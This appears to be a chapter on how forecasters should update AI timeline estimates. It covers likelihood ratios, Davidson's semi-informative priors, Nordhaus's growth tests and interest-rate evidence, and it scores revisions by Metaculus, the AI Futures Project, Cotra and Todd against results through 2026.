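Now suppose that progress in AI capabilities stalls during those two years. She thinks a stall had a 20% chance if the early view is right and a 60% chance if the late view is right. The ratio is one third, so her probability for the early view falls to 25%.

These percentages are invented, but ordinary growth is weak evidence about a cognitive threshold and much stronger evidence about an economic one. If the early view were that world growth reaches 20% a year by 2030, two years of ordinary growth might have only a 30% chance on that view, and her probability would fall from 50% to 23%.

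How far an estimate should move also depends on which result occurs. On her original numbers, unusually fast growth had a 10% chance under the early view and 1% under the late one. Observing such growth would raise the probability of the early view from 50% to 91%, but not observing it would lower that probability only slightly.

A forecaster can combine several observations by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the observations are independent given either hypothesis. If AI has already stalled, ordinary GDP growth adds almost no evidence, because it is expected whichever hypothesis is true. Similarly, ten benchmark records set by one new model are much weaker evidence than ten independent records would be, because they have a common cause.

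### What each kind of evidence bears on

| Evidence | Cognitive threshold | Economic threshold | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher benchmark scores | Moderate | Weak | Training on similar questions |
| Reliability on long, real tasks | Strong | Strong | Users choosing easier tasks |
| Lower prices for the same ability | Weak | Strong | Companies selling at a loss |
| Revenue | Weak | Moderate | Customers catching up with older models |
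| Adoption by firms | Weak | Moderate | Light or experimental use |
| Productivity growth | Weak | Strong, but late | An ordinary economic recovery |
| Job losses in exposed occupations | Weak | Moderate | Recession or overhiring |

These ratings are rough judgements, and they depend on what a forecaster already expects. Price is the clearest example of evidence that affects the two thresholds differently. If the price of Scholar's work fell by three quarters every year instead of by half, it would reach $50 an hour in about 2035 instead of 2040. A forecaster who learned of the faster decline should therefore move an economic forecast years earlier, but the date of Scholar's completion would stay the same.

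Reliability on real work bears on the economic threshold because employers pay for finished jobs, and on the cognitive threshold because a system must detect its own mistakes to finish long jobs. The success rate used to measure progress also matters. In 2026 OpenAI's agents improved much more at a 50% success rate than at 80%, which is better evidence of faster AI research than of progress towards replacing office workers.

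Forecasters can also agree on a fact and disagree about which threshold it bears on. Large companies have been slow to reorganise around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption mainly to organisations, which would make it evidence about diffusion. Patel, on the website of his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), blames the difficulty of getting humanlike work out of the models, not stodgy managers. If he is right, low adoption is also evidence that AI is further from an adult's abilities than its test scores suggest. New firms could help settle this because they have no old procedures to protect. They should need far fewer employees than older competitors if management is the obstacle, and about as many if AI lacks the abilities.

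### Impressive results and informative ones

A surprising result can leave a sensible forecast almost unchanged. In 2022, Google announced PaLM, a language model that could learn a new task from a few examples. Forecasters then argued online about whether this "few-shot learning" should change the weights in Cotra's biological anchors model. Some thought it should raise the weight on the lifetime anchor, which bases training requirements on a human childhood. Cotra had given that anchor less weight partly because machines needed much more experience than children do, and PaLM made this reason look weaker.

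Others replied that bees can learn from a few examples too, so the ability is a poor sign that a system is close to human level. Their better argument was that the ability was also expected under the rival anchors. Someone who believes that training for long projects will take enormous computation still expects language models to become excellent at short tasks first, so steady gains on short tasks are about equally likely on either view. If a forecaster gives the early view a 50% chance, and thinks a new model has a 95% chance of passing some exam on that view and 90% on the late one, a pass raises her probability for the early view to 51%. A failure would lower it to 33%.

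One participant was tired of being expected to shorten their timelines after every new system, and pointed out that people can't know which way to move their estimates without knowing what they had expected. This participant had changed their mind greatly over OpenAI's Dota-playing system, because they had thought such a game would require new methods for dividing long plans into parts, and OpenAI succeeded with a standard training method.

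The participants said that the lifetime anchor would gain support if models moved from short tasks to long ones more easily than expected, with little extra training on the long ones. This is hard to judge because Cotra's model already predicts some improvement of this kind, and nobody had written down how much. METR's time horizons come closest to measuring it, and they have probably grown faster than expected by most people who thought long training episodes were necessary. But AI companies also paid for practice environments and trained their models on longer programming tasks, so not all of this ability carried over from short tasks.

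### A jump that did not come

A forecaster can learn as much from an expected result that fails to appear as from one that does appear. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought AI might improve very quickly that year, as companies greatly increased the training that rewards models for correct answers and finished much larger training runs. One sign would have been a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about three hours.

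In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculates that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Progress was therefore faster than before, but not as fast as he had considered possible, and much of the gain could have been a single step in the spring with the model o3. He changed his probabilities for AI that can fully automate AI research and development:

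| Full automation of AI R&D | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

The first row implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53, as if the year's results were about half as likely in a world where automation comes before 2029 as in one where it comes later. He reasoned that automation before 2029 probably required AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that horizons would have to double every 96 days to get there. He gave this a 25% chance, and thought that full automation would probably take well over a year more.

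The other two rows suggest that the evidence also counted against very slow progress. If it had only counted against early dates, the ten points he removed should have gone to the later periods in proportion to their old sizes, one third to 2029–2032 and two thirds to the rest. He split them evenly. The numbers are round, so this may be an accident, but it fits his view that solid progress in 2025 also made it less likely that AI had reached a plateau soon after GPT-4.

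A reader suggested that Greenblatt was reacting too much to one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. Greenblatt replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of his update came from the whole year's evidence, and that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write it up. This is a good reply because several companies had increased the relevant training and none had produced the jump.

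He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's three hours, that rate would have given roughly seven hours by March 2026, but a model METR tested that month had a horizon of at least 16 hours. His update moved away from what happened next, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because in August 2025 he had seen one kind of fast progress fail to arrive. The later jump was new evidence for updating in the other direction.

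### Decades without success

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success from their failure so far. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes at the outset that every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2).

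*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 in the next year and 20% by 2036. If the failures continue through the end of 2026, the same rule gives a 12% chance by 2036.

Davidson thinks these numbers are too high because the rule starts from an absurd assumption. Before anyone has tried, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Its answers also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of success in the first ten years to 99%.

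He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. If this is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version

chance of success in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. To choose a better value, Davidson looks at loosely similar projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. He also looks at how rarely any technology has transformed work and society. He considers these comparisons weak, but uses them to set a range for 1/*N* from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. With *N* at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%.

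On these assumptions, the long record of failure is weak evidence that AGI is very hard. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised by decades of failure. In Davidson's framework, a forecaster who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have been very pessimistic before the research began.

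The answer also depends on when the trials start. Davidson begins in 1956, but someone could choose 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, or argue that people have been trying to automate work since the first societies. These are the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, as of 2020:

| First year counted | First-trial chance 1/100 | First-trial chance 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
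| 2000 | 12% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.22% |

In the last row, a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year at a modern laboratory. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial chance of 1/100, the result for a 5000 BC start rises to between 4% and 5%. The start date therefore matters much less when the forecaster counts effort instead of time.

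However, counting effort requires deciding how to measure it. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have ever done, Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If it is instead a 1% increase in the computation behind the largest training run, the estimate rises to 15%. His weighted average of all these versions is 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

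Developers have run trials, measured in computation, far faster than he expected. He cautiously assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, which at his forecast prices would buy about 2,200 times the computation used for GPT-3. In 2025, Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. Developers had therefore run in five years nearly all the trials that his cautious assumption spread over 16 years. Since none of them produced AGI on his definition, the estimated chance of success for each future trial should fall slightly, but more trials will also fit into the remaining years.

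A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 visual guide from Epoch AI, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and called the method useless. Davidson's answer to the first objection is that the method doesn't require literal trials, because its formula is equivalent to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. For example, a first-trial chance of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years, with a long tail after that. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of his original model's.

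The stronger complaint is that the method ignores what AI can already do. Davidson acknowledges this and intends the method as a starting point. If what has happened since 2020 is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, his 8% estimate rises to 47%. If the likelihood ratio is 2, it rises to 15%. For anyone forecasting now, this ratio matters more than the choice between 1956 and 2000 as the start date.

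### Nordhaus's tests for accelerating growth

Economic statistics could show whether a transformation is already on its way. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) looked for early signs of growth above 20% a year. In the model behind its tests, computers keep getting cheaper and can replace labour fairly easily, so firms spend a growing share of their money on them. Output then accelerates even though technology improves at a constant rate. That rate is 10% a year in one simulation described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*.

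Six things should be true if the economy is on this path:

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute machines for labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly |
| The ratio of capital to output is rising ever faster | No |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Yes, slowly |
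| Hidden gains from information technology are raising productivity in other industries | No |

Even for the two signs he found, extrapolating the trend puts rapid growth about a century or more away. The discussion post *Are we approaching the singularity?* asks whether this is a good test of AI timelines.

It's a good test for a transformation in which machines take over work gradually. In that case, these signs should appear decades before growth reaches 20%, so their absence makes such growth by mid-century much less likely. But many AI forecasters expect systems to go from helping programmers to doing most cognitive work within a few years. On that view, statistics from before ChatGPT would look ordinary whether the change was ten years away or a hundred, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The tests are even less relevant to a cognitive threshold, because a laboratory could finish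 Scholar without changing the result of any of the six.

Repeating the tests with current data would be useful. Information technology's share of capital would probably rise first, since companies are building so many data centres. That alone would be weak evidence, because investors would also fund data centres if they were wrong about AI. Faster productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't produce it would be much stronger evidence.

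### Interest rates

Bond prices depend on what investors expect over the next 30 years, so they might contain a forecast of transformative AI that people have backed with money. This is the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Someone who expects to be far richer in 20 years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by then. If many people think either of these things, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. A standard approximation is

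real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction,

where *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. They find that high long-term real interest rates in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada have tended to come before faster growth, and they get similar results from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Share prices are a worse guide, because fast growth raises companies' future profits but also the rate at which investors discount them. Extinction would make shares worthless.

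According to the original version of the argument, a forum post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

Low interest rates are stronger evidence against a confident forecast than against a moderate one. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows that "doom" and "bliss", in which AI makes everything so abundant that money is useless, have the same effect on bond prices, because a bond is worthless to its owner in either case. In their model, a 10% chance that one of them happens within 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly yield of a bond that pays out at the end of that time, while a 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Rates often move by 0.35 points for other reasons, so we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 2% or 10%, but a shared expectation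 of 50% should be visible.

Interest rates also provide no evidence about AI that matches human minds without transforming the economy. An investor could be sure that Scholar will exist in 2031 and still lend at 3%.

One objection to the theory itself, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can bring new things to buy as well as more of what people already have. People who will just have more of the same may value an extra dollar less. But if AI will lead to expensive drugs that add 30 years of life, people have a reason to save for them, which would hold rates down. It is also unclear whether people who fear extinction save less. Their savings matter only if they survive, so some may plan only for that case.

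Competition for control of AI systems would also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when AI takes over work, the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems, and that richer households get control of more of them. Households then want to hold capital when AI arrives, even if it earns little in the meantime, so they lend only at high interest rates. In the model's main scenarios, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If people would behave this way, ordinary interest rates are stronger evidence that few investors expect transformative AI soon.

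Investors may be wrong about AI, and trading corrects this kind of error poorly. A trader who thinks markets underestimate AI can bet that long-term interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money still matters.

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by studying changes in yields instead of their level. They looked at 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. On average, US Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points around a release and were still lower 15 trading days later. Yields on inflation-protected and corporate bonds moved similarly. In a simple version of their model, the average release led investors to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, or to expect slightly slower growth. Uncertainty about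 growth doesn't seem to explain the fall in yields.

If this is right, investors took AI seriously but found the new models disappointing, or at least reassuring. But the evidence is fragile. Each window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, so the 15 windows add up to 465 trading days in a period of about 500, and they include plenty of news about inflation and central banks. The statistical tests assume that release dates are effectively random. Ten-year Treasury yields rose by about 0.7 points over the two years, so other forces clearly mattered more. If yields reliably fell around releases, traders who noticed could have bought bonds beforehand until the pattern disappeared.

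### Changes of mind one can see coming

The same principle applies to a single forecaster. If she knows that next year's evidence will raise her probability on average, she should raise it today. In the example with even odds, a stall in AI progress had a 20% chance on the early view and a 60% chance on the late one, or 40% overall. A stall would lower her probability for the early view to 25%, and continued progress would raise it to 67%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 67%, the 50% she started with.

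Carlsmith, in an essay about the risk of an AI catastrophe, notes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. For example, someone who gives human-level AI by 2035 a 5% chance should think it at most 50% likely that they will ever raise that to 10%. If they expect to be convinced when they see the models of 2028, their 5% is too low.

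The changes a forecaster expects in an estimate should average to zero, but the direction of the next change can still be predictable. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance should usually expect that estimate to drift towards zero, with a small chance of a large rise. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a warning sign when sceptics keep moving towards what they doubted, though he allows an exception when a small risk depends on something likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will keep expanding their training runs until 2030. If they do, she gives human-level AI by 2035 a 25% chance, and if they don't, she gives it none. Her overall estimate is 20%, and she can correctly predict that it will probably rise to 25%, but she can't predict a rise much beyond that.

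Carlsmith wrote the essay partly because he had broken this rule himself. In 2023 he saw a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt himself take more seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming, and he had agreed. He had believed the prediction in the abstract without letting it affect his instincts. Forecasters who have long expected fluent, capable AI can make the same mistake when they first talk to it. Their reaction may show that they hadn't taken their own expectations into account, but if they had, the conversation gives them little new evidence.

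The cancelling rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to median dates, which most forecasters publish. Ines, whose median was 2040, gave AI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If it does, her probability for 2040 rises from 50% to 100%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 17%, so the changes cancel on average. But she also knows in advance that there is a 60% chance her median will be twenty years later by then, and this doesn't mean she has made a mistake. To check whether a forecaster has been changing their mind too predictably, one has to compare their probabilities for the same year.

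## How published forecasts have moved and how well they did

Few forecasters publish probabilities for the same event year after year, but the forecasting site Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020. One dates "weakly general" AI, which has to pass the four tests that include SAT mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other dates "general" AI and is harder. A single system has to:

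- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and do their best to unmask the machine;
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- answer 90% of the questions correctly in a large test of school and professional subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

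Both questions set cognitive thresholds, since neither limits the system's cost or requires anyone to use it. The model car task also tests physical skill. Neither question tests whether the system remembers events from the previous week, so Clerk might meet both thresholds.

The dates were much later in 2020. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's own median on Metaculus for weakly general AI that year was 2041. Longterm Wiki notes that the community's dates for general AI have tended to move earlier as AI improved. These are some more recent medians, with the 25% and 75% points in brackets:

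| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before December 2024 | October 2027 (Dec 2025 – Mar 2032) | July 2032 |
| December 2024 | May 2027 (Oct 2025 – Jan 2031) | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | November 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) |

Metaculus' median date for weakly general AI moved later by 13 months between December 2024 and June 2026, then earlier by almost ten months in the next four months. Metaculus doesn't publish reasons for the combined forecast, but new evidence probably explains most of the second change, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during those four months.

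In October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date can still be correct because the rules use the date of a system's first public description. Some forecasters seem to think such a system already exists, and others may not have updated old forecasts. The median can also move later because companies gain little by running a new model through the required tests.

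Metaculus users have also forecast the economy five years after AGI. Their median forecast for world economic growth is 7.4% a year, with the middle half of the distribution between 3.4% and 11.6%. They expect about 40% of the US population to have jobs, compared with about 60% now. These forecasters expect AGI to change the economy a great deal by then, but not to raise growth to 20% or 30% a year. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question, while about 1,900 forecast the date of general AI.

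### The AI Futures authors' dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland have recorded their reasons for many of their revisions, so changes in evidence can be separated from changes in method. In this table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 entries are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

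| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

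Kokotajlo's earliest entries are reconstructions. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and the group later converted this to a median of perhaps 2070. His forecast moved 20 years earlier during 2020, but the event being forecast also changed. The November figure was for the "point of no return", which could come before AGI.

The group published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to make a substantial difference. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later. When they published new dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about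 two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

Much of that lengthening came from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the group's median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, primarily because the group had improved how it modelled the automation of AI research rather than because of news about AI.

Some of the change came from evidence. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 in August 2025 after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just concluded that the jump he had thought possible that year hadn't come. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to the old model and "downlift", presumably referring to a METR study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group also changed its coding milestone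 from a "superhuman coder" to the slightly easier Automated Coder, which would by itself have made the dates earlier.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time they relied more on evidence, particularly the time horizons of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. But METR had also revised its set of tasks, and the trend on the new set was faster. Kokotajlo also changed an assumption by requiring a shorter time horizon for an Automated Coder, which accounts for roughly a third of his revision.

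### The condition added in August

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues, now including Brendan Halstead as a forecaster, published these dates for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

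Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland use the same model and disagree most about how far to trust it. Kokotajlo was impressed that the group's three methods agreed, so he moved the model's date only one month earlier. Halstead thought the model overconfident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He was glad to have made a similar adjustment in 2025, when he chose 2030 for a superhuman coder and the old model's date was December 2028.

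These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project adopted this condition because it considers such a forecast more informative than one that also depends on a guess about how likely a slowdown is. Anyone who had previously allowed for slowdowns would get an earlier date from the new condition alone. The forecasters don't estimate how much it contributed to the changes of about half a year in their dates since April.

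The condition matters more now that companies are discussing slowdowns. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Jensen Huang and Donald Trump disagreed.

### The November revision

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates again. They now forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

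Kokotajlo's forecast changed more between August and November than his headline dates show, because the milestone also changed. In August, his date of November 2027 was for automating coding. In November, his date of 2027 was for automating all of AI research. He had given that harder milestone only a 50% chance before 2029 in August.

The authors say METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the revision. They interpret it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

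One of their new methods keeps the old model but uses only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A simpler extrapolation of recent progress gives July or September, and an extrapolation of employees' reported productivity gives mid-2028.

When a model assigned such a low probability to something that then happened, that is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and thought there was a 40% chance of such a speed-up if the model was wrong. After seeing one, she should be only about 47% confident in the model, so she shouldn't rely much on its February date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusions.

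The observation is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times, and the share it attributes to AI is a guess. If the speed-up was 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing the range.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are now making an update they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

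### Whether forecasters updated too slowly

Lifland's AGI median moved earlier at every recorded revision from 2021 to April 2025, by 29 years in total. Even a careful forecaster's median can drift predictably, so his probabilities for a fixed year are a better test. In 2021 his forecasts for transformative AI resembled Karnofsky's, which put the chance by 2036 at slightly more than 10%. By July 2022 Lifland put it at about 20%, and by mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, which implies about a 50% chance by 2036.

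Carlsmith's rule implies that someone starting from 10% should think it at most 20% likely that they will ever reach 50%. Lifland's rise was therefore somewhat surprising if he was using the evidence well, but one such case doesn't show that he was using it badly. The comparison is also inexact because the forecasts changed from transformative AI to AGI. But his explanation suggests that he updated slowly. He had assumed that people interested in AI were biased towards early dates, and he later found that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

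Other forecasts shifted to earlier dates over the same period, including Cotra's and the surveyed researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence. These shifts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasters all saw the same new models, and a single surprise, such as the success of ChatGPT, could have moved every forecast.

From late 2022 to January 2025 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027, so he gave about even odds that it would arrive before 2028. When his median was 2030, he gave that no more than a 27% chance, and in November 2026 he and his co-authors gave it 35–65%. A forecaster who updates too slowly keeps revising in the same direction, so these reversals look more like overreaction, though the evidence may really have reversed.

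Others reversed too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* recounts that its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a video about why experts' forecasts had moved later, and that opinion was already shifting back when he published it. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra gives clearer evidence of slow updating. In January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because the trend might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours and put an 80% probability on less than 40 hours.

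If she had fully accepted a doubling time of four months, her median forecast would have been about 46 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. That measurement was too uncertain to prove the faster trend by itself.

### Scores for benchmarks and revenue

Enough short-range forecasts have been resolved to compare groups of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

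| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

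Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. He did better than most on time horizons, with a forecast of six hours. His forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. A forecaster could therefore have greatly underestimated AI's capabilities and still have correctly predicted its effect on the economy.

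Todd blames two mistakes for his misses. Like Cotra, he chose numbers between the long-run trend and the faster recent one, and the faster trend continued. He also treated each percentage point gained as equal progress. When a benchmark is new, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that looks stuck near zero can soon rise quickly.

These misses aren't independent, because better training for mathematics and programming would raise several of the scores at once. Todd also chose which forecasts to review. Benchmark forecasts did better in another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, in which 421 people recruited mostly through a newsletter and social media forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about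 a test of machine-learning research. They guessed too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against an actual 81%).

This group was unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and some already knew that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath when they answered. But they too underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

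### Forecasts about mathematics

The largest miss may be in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. That date was about four years later than in the 2023 survey, although the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence was five years earlier.

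In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd says AI "seems to have" solved it, but mathematicians have not yet validated the result, and he expects validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication before considering an award.

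Until then, the forecast should have a provisional score. If the proof is correct, AI reached the milestone 28 years before the surveyed median. If it contains a serious error, AI may still have solved other long-standing problems, because OpenAI claims hundreds of further results, which Todd accepts. To score the forecast, someone would then have to decide whether any of those results is comparable to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

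Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. If the proof holds up, it is evidence that the gap was small in mathematics, but weaker evidence about fields where ideas are harder to check. In July 2025, by contrast, former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

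### *AI 2027* against events

A detailed scenario can be scored by comparing the actual pace of events with the pace it predicted. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from roughly 65% in its April estimate. It calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

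The overall figure depends heavily on which predictions the authors include, and they dropped some whose dates had passed. It also varies with how the rest are averaged. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI was providing only 17% of the coding uplift they had predicted for that point. They reply that progress on this measure looks particularly slow because they have since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start.

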